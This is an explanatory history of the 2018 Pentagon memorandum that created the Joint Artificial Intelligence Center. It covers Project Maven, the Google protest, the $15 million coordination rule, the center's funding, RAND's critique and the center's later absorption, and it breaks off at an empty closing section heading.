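# The June 2018 memorandum that created the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

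## Why the Pentagon wanted a central AI office, 2016 to June 2018

On 27 June 2018 Patrick Shanahan, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed a memorandum ordering the creation of a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), an office to speed up and coordinate the American military's use of artificial intelligence. In 2022 the Defense Department absorbed the center into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

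### The officials, and the reach of a memorandum

The Deputy Secretary of Defense is the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and can direct the whole department by memorandum. Patrick Shanahan and Jack Shanahan, the Air Force lieutenant general who became the center's first director, are different people.

Patrick Shanahan assigned the department's Chief Information Officer (CIO), Dana Deasy, to build the center. Deasy (2018), in *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*, described the CIO as the Secretary of Defense's principal adviser on fields including information technology, cybersecurity and communications. Deasy had come from the bank JPMorgan Chase. Military Times noted when the order came out that he had been at the Pentagon for only a few weeks.

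That spring another official had looked like the more likely choice. Michael Griffin, a former head of NASA, had been Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering since February. Congress had created the post two years earlier to drive innovation in the department, but it carried less power than its title suggests. At a hearing on 17 April, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Promoting DOD's Culture of Innovation* (2019), a congressman asked how the job's sweeping new powers were working out, and Griffin answered that they were mostly powers "to offer advice". The next day he told senators that the office could not direct funding or programs, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Accelerating New Technologies to Meet Emerging Threats* (2018).

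The Deputy Secretary could do more, because federal law gives the Secretary of Defense authority over the department and the Deputy exercises whatever part of it the Secretary delegates. The Deputy can use a memorandum to create an office, assign staff, set deadlines and tell the department's components (the military services, combatant commands and defense agencies) to consult the new office, all effective on signature. But a later Deputy Secretary can cancel the order just as quickly. A statute must pass both chambers of Congress and normally needs the President's signature, but it binds the Secretary too, and only another statute can undo it.

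Congress appropriates money for stated purposes, and a memorandum cannot add to the total. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) pointed out that funding the center in fiscal 2018 might require congressional approval for a "reprogramming", a shift of funds from one purpose to another. Funding it in 2019 would mean changing spending bills already moving through Congress.

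Griffin gave the House committee an example of these limits. A four-star general had wanted some money to buy drones, hand them to the troops and let them work out a defense against drone swarms, but neither the general nor Griffin could send the money. When a congressman asked which law forbade it, Griffin said that none did. Officials presumed that they could not act without documented permission, and they could not properly spend money that Congress had not authorized and appropriated for the purpose. If that is right, an order from the Deputy Secretary was useful even without new funds, because it gave officials the permission.

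### The Defense Innovation Board's proposal

The idea of a central AI office predates all three men's time in their posts and goes back to the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers that the department set up in 2016. Its members have included Michael Bloomberg, Neil deGrasse Tyson and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who was its chairman, according to Defense One (2026). *JAIC*, a short note from the AI governance research group GovAI, quotes the board's call in October 2016 for "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" to advance applied research in AI and machine learning. This was one of many proposals. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the interim recommendations at the board's first meeting also covered a chief innovation officer, a career track for computer scientists and a security review by Cyber Command. The board could only advise,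 so the department did not have to act on its recommendations.

Schmidt explained part of the reasoning to the House committee in April 2018. Machine learning needs data to train on, and the Pentagon had a great deal of data that it either did not store or stored in systems whose programmers had died. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organization CNA, told Breaking Defense in June that the military did not keep everything its sensors collected, and that what it kept was often in formats that machine learning could not easily use. The data problem is probably the best argument for a central office in particular, because a single service can tidy its own records but cannot make the other services adopt the same formats.

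The more familiar argument was about China. Schmidt reminded the committee that the Chinese government had publicly set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Military Times' *Pentagon developing artificial intelligence center* (2018) reported his warning that China would be ahead by 2025. This rivalry explains the Pentagon's hurry better than its choice of a central office, since a department worried about China could equally have given more money to the AI projects it already had.

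### Project Maven and the Google protest

The department's first large step was narrower than the board's proposal. On 26 April 2017, Robert Work, Patrick Shanahan's predecessor as Deputy Secretary, signed the department's memorandum *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. Work wrote that the department had taken only "tentative steps" in AI and needed to move much faster.

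Maven's first task was to analyze video from drones over the territory of the Islamic State, which were sending back more footage than human analysts could watch. Work told the team to organize the labeling of that footage, develop or buy algorithms that could learn from the labels, find the computing power, and then fit the results into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. The first algorithms were to detect objects in the video, classify them and raise alerts. Defense One's *Project Maven Overseer Will Lead Pentagon's New AI Center* says the software was meant to search for the right truck or person, and an analyst would then decide about targeting or any other next step.

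Work placed the team under the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence but had it report directly to the Deputy Secretary every month. In the memorandum, he also told the team to consolidate existing AI initiatives across defense intelligence. Maven was therefore already a small experiment in centralization, limited to intelligence and based on the same kind of memorandum that Patrick Shanahan used fourteen months later. Work evidently did not consider a memorandum alone a lasting basis, because he called for converting it within three months into a Directive-Type Memorandum, a more formal type of internal policy.

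Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the center. Defense One acknowledged the board's recommendation but called Work the "real originator". Work credited the board when he spoke to Breaking Defense after the June 2018 order, and regretted that the department had taken so long. The two accounts are compatible, since Work was Deputy Secretary when the board made its proposal.

Google supplied some of Maven's AI. Its first contract was worth $9 million, but Breaking Defense reported that Google expected it to grow to $15 million and eventually $250 million. After the news site Gizmodo revealed Google's part in the project, more than 3,000 employees signed an open letter saying that the company should not "build warfare technology". They objected that the military could use the software's analysis of surveillance video to aim lethal drone strikes. At the start of June 2018, Google announced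 that it would not renew the contract.

Work replied that the technology could also save lives by helping the military kill terrorists before they attacked or call off strikes that would have hurt bystanders. He added that Google was itself cooperating on AI with parts of the Chinese government. In his first argument, Work accepted that video analysis would feed into decisions about strikes, so he did not really contradict the employees. The two sides disagreed about whether better information makes such strikes more acceptable, and whether a company that sells to the general public should help with them at all. Work's point about China accused Google of inconsistency, but even if the accusation was fair, it did not answer the employees' objection.

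The board had proposed a center a year and a half before the protest letter, and the Secretary of Defense discussed one publicly weeks before Google's announcement, so the protest cannot be the reason the Pentagon wanted it. The protest did leave the department with a practical worry about whether technology companies would work with it. Representative Elise Stefanik told the April hearing that companies working on AI had said they were reluctant to deal with the Pentagon, and she asked Schmidt how to overcome this. Schmidt, who was still a technical adviser to Google's parent company, had stayed out of the Maven dispute and declined to discuss it, but guessed that the industry would settle on common principles for the use of AI. The first paragraph of Patrick Shanahan's memorandum paired a call for boldness with a commitment to military ethics and AI safety, which Breaking Defense attributed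 to the Google dispute. The same memorandum included Maven in the new center's work.

### April 2018: a plan and a count

Secretary of Defense Jim Mattis raised the plan in public on 12 April 2018. At a U.S. House hearing, Representative Seth Moulton asked who in the government was responsible for AI research. Mattis named Griffin, then said that the department was "looking at a joint office" where it would concentrate all its AI efforts.

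That was not yet an announcement, but the plan became firmer within days. *Pentagon to establish Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* (Doubleday, 2018) reported that on 13 April Griffin said at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the center would include parts of the intelligence community. At a hearing on 17 April, Schmidt still described the proposal as under review, while Griffin said that the department would establish a center and that he believed it came "under my area". By 18 April Griffin had told senators that the Secretary and the Deputy had made the decision, and that the research office was working out who should lead the center, where it should sit and which projects it should take.

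The last of those questions was awkward because there were so many candidates. Griffin told the House committee that, according to a recent briefing, the department had 592 separate projects related to AI, but said he could not verify the figure. He described them to the senators as projects with AI "as some piece of them", a loose definition that would cover both basic research and tools nearly ready for the field. News reports soon repeated the 592 as the department's own count. The figure is better evidence that nobody was keeping close track of the department's AI work than of how much AI the military had.

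Mattis had spoken of pulling all the efforts together. Griffin disagreed, at least about the extent, saying, "They do not all belong in the new AI center." Military Times reported that he wanted small projects close to completion to go on to prototyping, where a larger AI program could not hold them up. His objection has merit, because a central office that had to review several hundred projects would have added another layer of approval to a Pentagon that he and the board both complained was too slow. But a center that took only a few large projects would leave most of the scattered work and data where they were.

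### What Congress was drafting

Meanwhile, members of Congress were writing their own AI provisions. Stefanik had introduced a bill for a national commission on AI, but the main bill for such provisions was the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2019, the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. At the Senate hearing on 18 April, Senator Gary Peters mentioned work on NDAA language about AI and asked whether Congress should do anything to help the planned center. Griffin said no: "I think we can do this with the authorities that we have." He said he would come back to ask for help if a regulatory obstacle turned up.

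The House and the Senate took different approaches. A subcommittee draft from early May, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 5515—FY19 National Defense Authorization Bill*, would have had Griffin's office set up and lead an Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Policy and Oversight Council. The listed members included the heads of the military services, the department's comptroller and the director of its research agency DARPA, but not the CIO. The Under Secretary could add other officials. A separate section would have ordered a review of military AI through the Defense Innovation Board and Griffin's office, with a first report after 180 days and a full one after a year.

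The Senate's version left the choice of who would be in charge more open but described the work in more detail. Section 226 of the U.S. Senate's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018) would have required the Secretary to establish "a set of activities" to coordinate the department's AI efforts and, within 180 days of enactment, to put a senior official in charge of coordination. That official would have had to write a strategic plan, help develop ethical and legal policies, and ensure that the services' AI programs matched the department's priorities. The section named neither a center nor a particular office, so the Secretary could have chosen the CIO, Griffin or someone else.

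Both chambers of Congress had begun to legislate on AI before Patrick Shanahan signed the memorandum on 27 June 2018. The House passed its version of the defense bill on 24 May, and the Senate replaced it with its own text on 18 June. The Senate text could accommodate the choice of Deasy, while the House draft would have put AI policy under Griffin. The chambers still had to agree on a common text when Shanahan signed. The final act became law on 13 August, 47 days after the memorandum, with a provision on joint AI activities as its Section 238.

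## What the memorandum ordered

Patrick Shanahan began the memorandum by writing that the department had to pursue AI with "boldness and alacrity while ensuring strong commitment to military ethics and AI safety". He directed Deasy to establish the center to accelerate the delivery of AI capabilities, scale their effect across the whole department, and synchronize the components' existing AI work. Jack Shanahan used the same three verbs to describe the center to Congress in Department of Defense testimony the following year.

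In Pentagon usage a capability is something that troops or staff can use, so the goal was mainly to get AI into service. The Defense Innovation Board had proposed a somewhat different center, which would coordinate AI research across the department, keep in touch with company and university laboratories, and teach the rest of the Pentagon about the technology. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, 2020), a study from the research organization RAND, reprinted the proposal. Patrick Shanahan left research with Griffin, who would "continue to promote development of new AI technologies, systems, and concepts".

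The memorandum gave the center the main responsibility for carrying out the AI strategy that the department had sent to Congress that month, according to Inside Government Contracts (2018), a blog by lawyers at Covington. The strategy was still classified, so the memorandum was then the best public guide to what the Pentagon intended.

### The four tasks

The center's most urgent task was to launch National Mission Initiatives (NMIs), which Patrick Shanahan defined as large AI projects aimed at "a cluster of closely related, urgent, joint challenges". In military usage, "joint" means involving more than one service, so a maintenance problem with a helicopter that several services fly might qualify. Shanahan told the center to develop the initiatives in partnership with the services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and whoever was responsible for the relevant mission.

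Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan left the choice of initiatives to Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) attributes several specific initiatives to the memorandum, including predictive maintenance and disaster relief. This is probably a mistake, since the accounts from 2018 mention only Project Maven by name.

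The center also had to build a common foundation of tools, shared data, reusable technologies, processes and expertise for the whole department. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Patrick Shanahan tied this work to the department's move to cloud computing. This part of the order dealt with the data problem Schmidt had described in April. Larry Lewis, the CNA analyst, told Breaking Defense that the foundation would supply things the department lacked, starting with processes for curating data. He also saw a use for a central body of experts. He said not everyone needed a doctorate in data science, but those who could develop algorithms had to work with people who understood military operations.

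This was probably the hardest task, because the center had to build the foundation while the services held much of the data. The center could cite Patrick Shanahan's general instruction that all offices and personnel provide "all reasonable support", but a service could always argue that a particular request was unreasonable.

The center was also to work with other parts of government, companies, universities and allies to make the military's needs known, solve urgent operational problems and adapt AI technology to military purposes. Lewis thought it important that Patrick Shanahan had explicitly mentioned industry and academia, and expected the prominent language on ethics and safety to help after the Google protest. But Inside Government Contracts noted that Patrick Shanahan listed the resources for working with industry and academia, and coordination with the rest of the government and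 other countries, as issues for future consideration.

Finally, the center had to work with the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary's civilian staff, to develop a governance framework and standards for AI. The opening line about ethics and safety contained no rule that a program manager could follow, so any such rule would have to come from this task. At a July 2018 meeting, the Defense Innovation Board agreed to help by drafting AI principles for defense, covering ethical development and use, humanitarian considerations, and short-term and long-term safety.

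At the board's July meeting, Brendan McCord, the head of machine learning at the Pentagon's Silicon Valley outpost DIUx, presented the center in slightly different terms. *'Exciting, Crucial' Time in Artificial intelligence Development, Official Tells Innovation Board* (Ferdinando, 2018) listed his four themes: turning the technology into decisions and results, developing partnerships, attracting talented people, and supporting the National Defense Strategy. Unlike the memorandum's four tasks, these themes included recruitment but not governance. Governance did lag, and the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) found that by March 2020 the center had adopted ethical principles but still needed, among other things, a standard definition of AI.

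### Deadlines and money

Patrick Shanahan gave Deasy 30 days, until 27 July 2018, to consult the rest of the department and report back. The report had to include a list of the first National Mission Initiatives, a resource plan for fiscal 2018 and 2019, and an estimate of the staff the center would need.

The second deadline is less clear. The initiatives on the list were "to be launched within the next 90 days", which could mean 90 days from the signing of the memorandum (25 September) or 90 days from Deasy's report (25 October, if he delivered it on 27 July). Breaking Defense counted from the signing but gave the date as 27 September, apparently by counting three calendar months. The phrase comes straight after the instruction to report, which suggests the October date. But fiscal 2018 ended on 30 September, and Patrick Shanahan wanted money in time to "enable implementation of select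 AI initiatives in FY 18", which suggests the September date.

Military Times reported that he told the department's comptroller, its chief financial officer, to look for funding options in the current fiscal year, though his main concern was 2019 and beyond. Using those options might still require Congress to approve a reprogramming. Military Times thought Congress would probably include some funding for the center in the 2019 NDAA, because AI research had support there.

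Robert Work called the center's initial funding "quite modest". Futurism, a technology news site, reported in July that the department, in a request to Congress, had estimated the center's cost at about $1.7 billion over several years. The two accounts can both be right, since Work was speaking only of the initial funding and Congress had yet to appropriate the larger sum.

### The $15 million rule

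The memorandum's main demand on the rest of the Pentagon came in a single paragraph, which Tarraf reprinted in full. Patrick Shanahan wrote that components were "highly encouraged to collaborate with the JAIC" whenever they started a new AI initiative, and that they "will initially coordinate" with the center each AI initiative that totals more than $15 million a year. He wrote that the purpose was to make sure the department was creating "Department-wide advantages".

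The memorandum required the components to coordinate "with the JAIC", but Breaking Defense reported that they had to coordinate with the CIO, and Military Times reported that they had to coordinate with the services. The difference between the center and the CIO was small in practice, because the center's director reported to Deasy, the CIO. Requiring coordination with the services would have been a very different rule, because the services ran many of the projects themselves.

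Suppose the Army spends $10 million a year on software that predicts when truck engines will fail, and the Navy spends $40 million a year on software that detects submarines in sonar recordings. The Army's project falls below the threshold. Patrick Shanahan encouraged the Army to work with the center from the start, but the Army can decline and carry on. The Navy must bring its project to the center, whose staff might point out that another component has already labeled similar recordings, or that the Navy is about to pay for a tool it could borrow. The Navy can reject this advice. Both services keep control of their budgets, and the center cannot cancel either project.

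AI projects in the services and defense agencies stayed under the authority of whoever ran them, even if they exceeded $15 million. Breaking Defense overstated the rule when it described the center as having oversight of almost all this work, with projects under $15 million left to whoever ran them. Tarraf learned from several interviews in the department that the center could neither direct investments nor halt projects that did not fit the department's strategy. It could catalogue projects, but Tarraf doubted a catalogue would do much to spread AI through the department.

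The rule's limited demands fit Griffin's warning against pulling every project into the center, and Military Times saw his concern reflected in the threshold. But the rule gave the center little help with the problems that most needed a central office. If a service preferred to keep its own data formats, the center could only try to persuade it to change.

The threshold was also easy to avoid. It applied to annual spending, so a project costing $14 million a year for ten years would never cross it. A component could split a large project into several smaller ones, and Tarraf found that nobody could say clearly who decided what counted as an AI initiative. Patrick Shanahan seems to have regarded the figure as provisional, since he wrote "initially" and ordered an annual review of it. He did not say whether he expected it to rise or fall, but Breaking Defense presumed that it would rise as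 AI projects became routine.

He also told the center's director to keep an accounting of the department's AI initiatives, which the Pentagon badly needed. A defense contractor said in June 2018 that the department thought it was funding only 38 AI programs until his company's audit found 593, according to MeriTalk. That is one more than the figure Griffin had given Congress, so both probably come from the same count. The accounting also covered projects below $15 million, which made it broader than the duty to coordinate. But the center could list only the projects it knew about, and in 2020 the DoD Inspector General was still recommending a process to count AI projects accurately. The CIO agreed to set up a central repository and review the department's AI projects twice a year.

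### The order to move Project Maven

In his instructions for Deasy's list, Patrick Shanahan named the groups Deasy should consult and added that this work should also include Project Maven, which "will be transitioned to the JAIC". Breaking Defense took this to mean that Maven would be the first NMI, but it could also mean that Maven's team should help draw up the list. Either way, the project was to move to the center, but in that clause Shanahan set no date for the move and made nobody responsible for it.

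Maven was an attractive acquisition for a new office because it already had a team, software in development and support in Congress. Lawmakers wanted to add to its budget after Google's withdrawal, according to *Deasy directed to establish Pentagon's Joint AI Center* (Doubleday, 2018). Military Times suggested that the transfer might be a way to keep the project going without Google.

The Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence had less to gain, since he would give up a successful project to the CIO. Maven's team would also no longer report directly to the Deputy Secretary and would have to go through the center's director and then Deasy.

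### The CIO or Research and Engineering

Patrick Shanahan chose Deasy over Griffin, who had expected the center to come under his office. Breaking Defense called Griffin a far more prominent advocate of AI than Deasy and noted that the memorandum gave Griffin no clear role in the center.

Patrick Shanahan might have preferred the CIO because of the center's tasks. The common foundation depended on data, software tools and cloud computing, and Deasy already ran the department's cloud efforts, including the large JEDI contract. MeriTalk expected the overlap to bring the cloud and AI projects closer together. Tarraf offers some support for this view, concluding that an organization that wants to use AI widely in its administration must work closely with the officials who run its data and computing infrastructure.

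The argument is weaker for AI on the battlefield. Tarraf judged that some administrative uses of AI were ready for wide adoption, while most uses in intelligence and combat would take longer because the algorithms were fragile and nobody yet had a good way to test them. Those were research problems, which were Griffin's responsibility. Patrick Shanahan's choice therefore made most sense if the center would concentrate on technology that already worked. It also left the center one step removed from the Deputy Secretary, whose authority it would need whenever a service refused to cooperate. Some of Tarraf's interviewees wanted the center to report directly to the Secretary or the Deputy, which the department later arranged for the center's successor.

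Outside experts mostly welcomed the order. Work told Breaking Defense that he was "very excited", although he thought it had come late. He expected the center to help spread AI in military operations and the department's business functions, and called it a "welcome first step" in response to the plans of China and, to a lesser extent, Russia. He cautioned that there was still a lot to learn about the center's mission. Sam Bendett, who studies the Russian military at CNA, said that Russia's defense ministry had two centers for breakthrough technologies but no agency-wide AI center.

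Lewis called the order "a big deal" and approved of how little it centralized. Patrick Shanahan had stressed several times that the center would collaborate with the services, and Lewis expected it to give them focus and shared resources that each could use in its own way. He could not tell where Griffin fitted in, and said the Pentagon would have to work that out over time, perhaps in its forthcoming AI strategy.

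## How the order was carried out, and where Project Maven went

On December 11, 2018, Deasy told a House subcommittee that the center was "up and running and open for business" with a staff of nearly 30, including ten people the services had recently sent. He planned to pair those ten with experienced data scientists from outside and later return them to their services to pass on what they had learned.

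### The first four initiatives

In his written testimony, Deasy gave four examples of early mission initiatives. "Perception" would speed up the analysis of intelligence from drones and other sensors, and would include Project Maven. Predictive maintenance would warn of equipment faults before they caused breakdowns. The disaster relief initiative would help rescuers search an area and decide where to send aid. "Cyber sensemaking" would detect skilled intruders inside the department's networks.

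Only two of these projects were both new and already under way. In March 2019, FedScoop's *White House looks to fund DOD's Joint AI Center* reported that the center was piloting predictive maintenance and disaster relief, while a project with U.S. Cyber Command was still in preparation. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists cyber sensemaking as a plan for fiscal 2020. The perception project was Maven, which already existed.

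The plans had changed since the summer. The Department of Defense's *Reprogramming Action* (2018), which asked Congress for the center's first money, proposed starting with predictive maintenance and "strategic reasoning in wargaming". Deasy's examples in December included disaster relief but not wargaming. He called disaster relief an inspiring, life-saving mission and hoped it would draw in other agencies, universities, charities and allies. Deasy did not mention Google, but the department had just lost it as a contractor over drone strikes and had an obvious reason to begin with hurricanes and wildfires. Disaster relief was also practical because the team could reuse tools from Maven.

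All four were meant as National Mission Initiatives, which the center usually led itself, with teams of its own staff and experts on rotation from elsewhere in the department. In a Component Mission Initiative (CMI), the component that had the problem was responsible for organizing the project, and the center helped with tools, advice and industry contacts. By March 2019 the help could include money, according to *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Jack Shanahan's (2019) testimony to a Senate subcommittee. He expected the number of CMIs to grow quickly in fiscal 2020 and mentioned early talks on subjects as different as suicide prevention and war planning.

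### Predicting engine trouble in H-60 helicopters

Predictive maintenance started with the H-60, the helicopter family that includes the Army's Black Hawk. Deasy said that there was enough data to train algorithms and that the center could clearly define the return on investment. The project also supported Secretary Mattis's order that the services keep more of their equipment ready for use. *Mission Ready*, a July 2020 article from the center, added that several services fly the H-60, so a tool that worked for one might work for the others.

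The center's first partner was the 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, an Army unit that flies special operations forces. It was unusually well prepared. Slusser's *The Power of Data Analytics in Aviation Sustainment* traces its data program to 2011, when the regiment could not get a consistent figure for what it cost to fly a helicopter. At the kickoff meeting with the center, the regiment used live data to show that one engine, the YT-706, was the leading source of cost, mission problems and maintenance work in its MH-60M fleet. The center therefore began with "hot starts", in which an engine overheats during startup and needs maintenance.

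Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the Engine Health Model, which estimates the probability of a hot start. They trained it on engine pressures, temperatures and speeds recorded during the regiment's flights, looking for combinations of readings that tend to come before trouble. According to Carnegie Mellon's *Machine Learning Identifies Precursors of Engine Failure* (2021), the main difficulty was that the regiment maintained its helicopters so well that nearly all the recordings came from healthy engines. A machine learning system usually needs many examples of whatever it has to recognize. The researchers partly got around this by building the physics of the engine into their models, so the software did not have to learn everything from examples.

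The university delivered the model as a script, and the regiment's programmers adapted it to run on the military network. For remote bases with poor connections, they also built a laptop kit that could download data from the aircraft, run the model and show the predictions to a mechanic.

Deasy had told the House subcommittee that data would be the obstacle "hitting us over and over again", and he was right about the H-60 project. Mechanics had filed many repairs under vague or wrong codes, so the records did not reliably show which part had failed. Software that read the mechanics' written notes and corrected the codes became a second product. Slusser credited the regiment's programmers with developing a tool of this kind, while JAIC (2020) presented its Work Unit Code Corrector as the center's work in partnership with the regiment.

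By July 2020 the regiment was using the engine model to plan maintenance and to keep doubtful engines off critical or remote missions. This was a real result, because people outside the center were using its product daily. Although the center had chosen the H-60 partly because the payoff would be easy to measure, Slusser, the center's July article and Carnegie Mellon do not report how many missions the model saved, how often its warnings were right or how it affected costs. Carnegie Mellon mentions a possible saving of more than $100 million a year, but for its earlier work on the Air Force's F-16 fighters.

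The project also had features of both kinds of initiative. It was officially national, but the first working model served one regiment, which had supplied the problem, the data and much of the programming. The center brought the partners together and took responsibility for distributing the product. Its contract work with Carnegie Mellon ended in September 2020, and the researchers continued under the Army's AI Task Force.

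### What the center asked for and what it got

In June 2018 the department asked Congress to let it move $75 million to the center within the fiscal 2018 budget, with $70 million for research and development and $5 million for personnel. It forecast research and development costs of $1,745.6 million for fiscal years 2018 to 2023, which is the source of the widely reported $1.7 billion. Most of that was planned for 2020 to 2022, at $414.1 million a year.

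This route did not need a new law, but the center's first $75 million still depended on legislators' consent. Cassano (2018), in *Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Programs Get Huge Boost in the NDAA*, explained that such a request goes to the appropriations committee for approval, not to the whole of Congress. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense objected that starting a new program this way "short circuits" congressional oversight.

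The center then received much less money than forecast. FedScoop reported in March 2019 that it had received less than $90 million since its creation. Five months later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon AI Leader Optimistic About More Money, New Projects in 2020* put the allocation for 2019 alone at $93 million, close to the $89.1 million the department had forecast for that year. The two figures do not quite agree, but together they suggest that little of the $75 million requested for 2018 reached the center, unless the $93 million included money left over from that year.

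For fiscal 2020 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which by then handled the center's budget, requested $208.8 million for research and development, about half of the original forecast. In the same document, it projected spending of only $34.1 million a year from 2021 to 2024. The agency said the 2020 figure had risen from zero because the center had moved from the CIO's budget to the agency's. That explains why the line was new but not its size, since the CIO had never had that much for the center.

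Inside Defense put the 2020 request at $268 million, which is higher than the agency's research figure, probably because that figure left out operating money. Congress appropriated $242 million, and the department then asked for $290 million for 2021, as Inside Defense reported from a briefing by Jack Shanahan. The $34.1 million in the multi-year plan was badly wrong within a year. The center did not run out of money in 2021, but nobody planning a long project in 2019 could have relied on the published figures.

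### RAND's criticism, and the case for coordination

In December 2018 Jack Shanahan asked RAND for an independent assessment of the Defense Department's position in AI. Congress had called for such a study in the fiscal 2019 NDAA, and RAND's researchers consulted the congressional staff who had drafted the provision. The researchers interviewed 59 people in the department, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine at universities. They also wrote six historical case studies and reviewed the department's AI investments in an annex that is not public.

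In the study, published in December 2019, Tarraf concluded that the department had failed to give the center the visibility, authorities and resource commitments it needed, "making it exceedingly difficult for the JAIC to succeed". Tarraf objected that the center had no authority to enforce its duty to coordinate projects above $15 million. The visibility problem was that many interviewees inside and outside the department did not know what the center was for, and those with an opinion disagreed. Some wanted a library of good practice, others a specialist office for a few technical jobs, and others an agency answering directly to the Secretary or the Deputy. Tarraf doubted that better publicity would help, because the department itself had not decided what it wanted the center to be.

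Tarraf wrote that there was no basis for judging whether the center had enough money, and instead criticized how far ahead its funding was committed. Companies that had reorganized around AI told the researchers that they had needed large commitments over about five years, tied to a plan with measurable goals. The center had no such plan, and its mission of spreading AI through the whole department was too vague to produce one. The $34.1 million in the multi-year budget fits this criticism.

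Deasy and Jack Shanahan had defended the center's limited role before RAND reported. In nearly identical words, they told Congress that coordinating the large projects meant getting components to use common tools, manage data well, test rigorously and follow shared technical standards, not controlling the projects' execution or funding. In the public summary of its AI strategy, the Department of Defense said it wanted to leave so much to the services because it expected the most important uses of AI to come from troops experimenting in the field, far from any central office. Jack Shanahan added that more funding and staff would not change the department until the services had enough people who understood how to put AI to use.

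The H-60 project partly supports them. The regiment knew which engine was causing trouble and had the data to prove it, and the center could not have learned that through authority over the regiment's budget. But the regiment was a willing partner, and RAND's criticism applies to unwilling ones. To draw those in, Jack Shanahan was counting on the common foundation as "an incentive for people to come into the JAIC", since a laboratory might give up its homemade system if the center offered a better one for free. In August 2019 he had little to offer, because the center was still building a minimal version on a temporary cloud service while it waited for JEDI, which the department canceled in 2021.

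RAND's evidence also has limits. The center paid for the study, which recommended giving the center more power. The interviews are evidence that people were confused about the center's role, but not that stronger authority would have produced better AI. The comparison with industry is loose, because a chief executive can move a company's money and the Secretary of Defense mostly cannot move the department's. Even so, the two sides disagreed less than it appears. Deasy and Jack Shanahan both said that the center would take on a greater role in the components' programs "when properly resourced", so they seem to have seen coordination without control as a first stage. Tarraf proposed two ways of giving the center more authority. One would probably require help from Congress, and the department could adopt the other under its existing procedures.

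### From an ethics commitment to five principles

The Defense Innovation Board began its work on ethics in July 2018. It held public discussions and consulted academics, company staff and military officers before approving its recommendations in October 2019. On 24 February 2020 Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted five principles based on those recommendations, covering both combat and other uses of AI.

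Under the principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. People must exercise judgment and remain answerable for what the systems do, and developers must take deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias. Staff must be able to understand and audit how a system was made. Each system needs a defined purpose and testing throughout its life, and operators must be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

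These were more specific than Patrick Shanahan's sentence about military ethics and AI safety, and the center could build rules on them. But they banned no particular use of AI and would not have settled the argument between Google's employees and Robert Work. The demand for reliability was also ahead of the technology, since Tarraf found that the methods for testing military AI were still poor.

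### The change of approach in 2020

By July 2020 the center was running six mission initiatives. The maintenance project had become "Joint Logistics", partly because of a reorganization within the center and partly because it now covered supplies too. As well as developing its own products, the team was now to find AI tools that the services and combatant commands had already made and share them through the common foundation.

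Lieutenant General Michael Groen of the Marine Corps, who became director that October after Jack Shanahan retired, made this the main approach and called it "JAIC 2.0". He thought the center had learned a great deal from its early projects but would never transform the department by delivering products one at a time. The center would keep building some tools but put more of its effort into helping the services build their own, with shared data, software and expert advice.

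He had a good case, since the center had spent about two years getting one engine model into use with one well-prepared regiment, while the department had hundreds of AI projects. Services may also have been more willing to accept help with their own projects than to adopt someone else's. The new approach was close to what Larry Lewis had hoped for in June 2018. It made the common foundation the most important part of the work, though it had been the slowest part of the original order.

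### Project Maven after the order

Patrick Shanahan ordered Maven moved to the center, and Deasy and Jack Shanahan both told Congress that Maven's efforts were part of the Perception initiative. But the intelligence under secretary's office kept running the project, and in August 2019 Air & Space Forces Magazine still described it as a separate initiative. Jack Shanahan, who had led Maven before he took charge of the center, brought Maven's methods with him.

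Maven also had more money than the office that was supposed to absorb it. *Omnibus hands $100M increase to Pentagon's artificial-intelligence 'pathfinder'* (Doubleday, 2018) reports that in March 2018 Congress gave Maven $131 million for the fiscal year, more than four times the department's request, through a budget line that supported the intelligence under secretary. Cassano reported that the 2019 NDAA then authorized $93.1 million, up from $16 million in the previous year's act. The apparent sixfold increase is misleading, because an authorization sets a level of spending that the appropriations law need not follow, and Congress had appropriated far more than $16 million for 2018.

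In 2022 the department planned to divide Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery for the government, would take the part that detects objects in images, and the rest would go to the CDAO, the center's successor. In 2026 the name survives most visibly in the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources for commanders and their staffs. The system belongs to the Super Intelligence Office, as the CDAO has been called since November. Part of Maven therefore ended up where Patrick Shanahan had wanted it, but only after the center had disappeared.

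The department has given no public reason for leaving the 2018 order unfulfilled. It may have been because the order set no deadline, or because the intelligence under secretary had an interest in keeping the project. Moving Maven's staff might have taken only another memorandum, but moving its money would probably have required the agreement of Congress, which had just quadrupled the project's budget without moving it. Maven also worked with classified drone video and served intelligence analysts, so there was a reasonable case for keeping it with the intelligence staff. There is no public evidence to decide between these explanations.

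## How the center entered the law and was absorbed, 2018 to 2026

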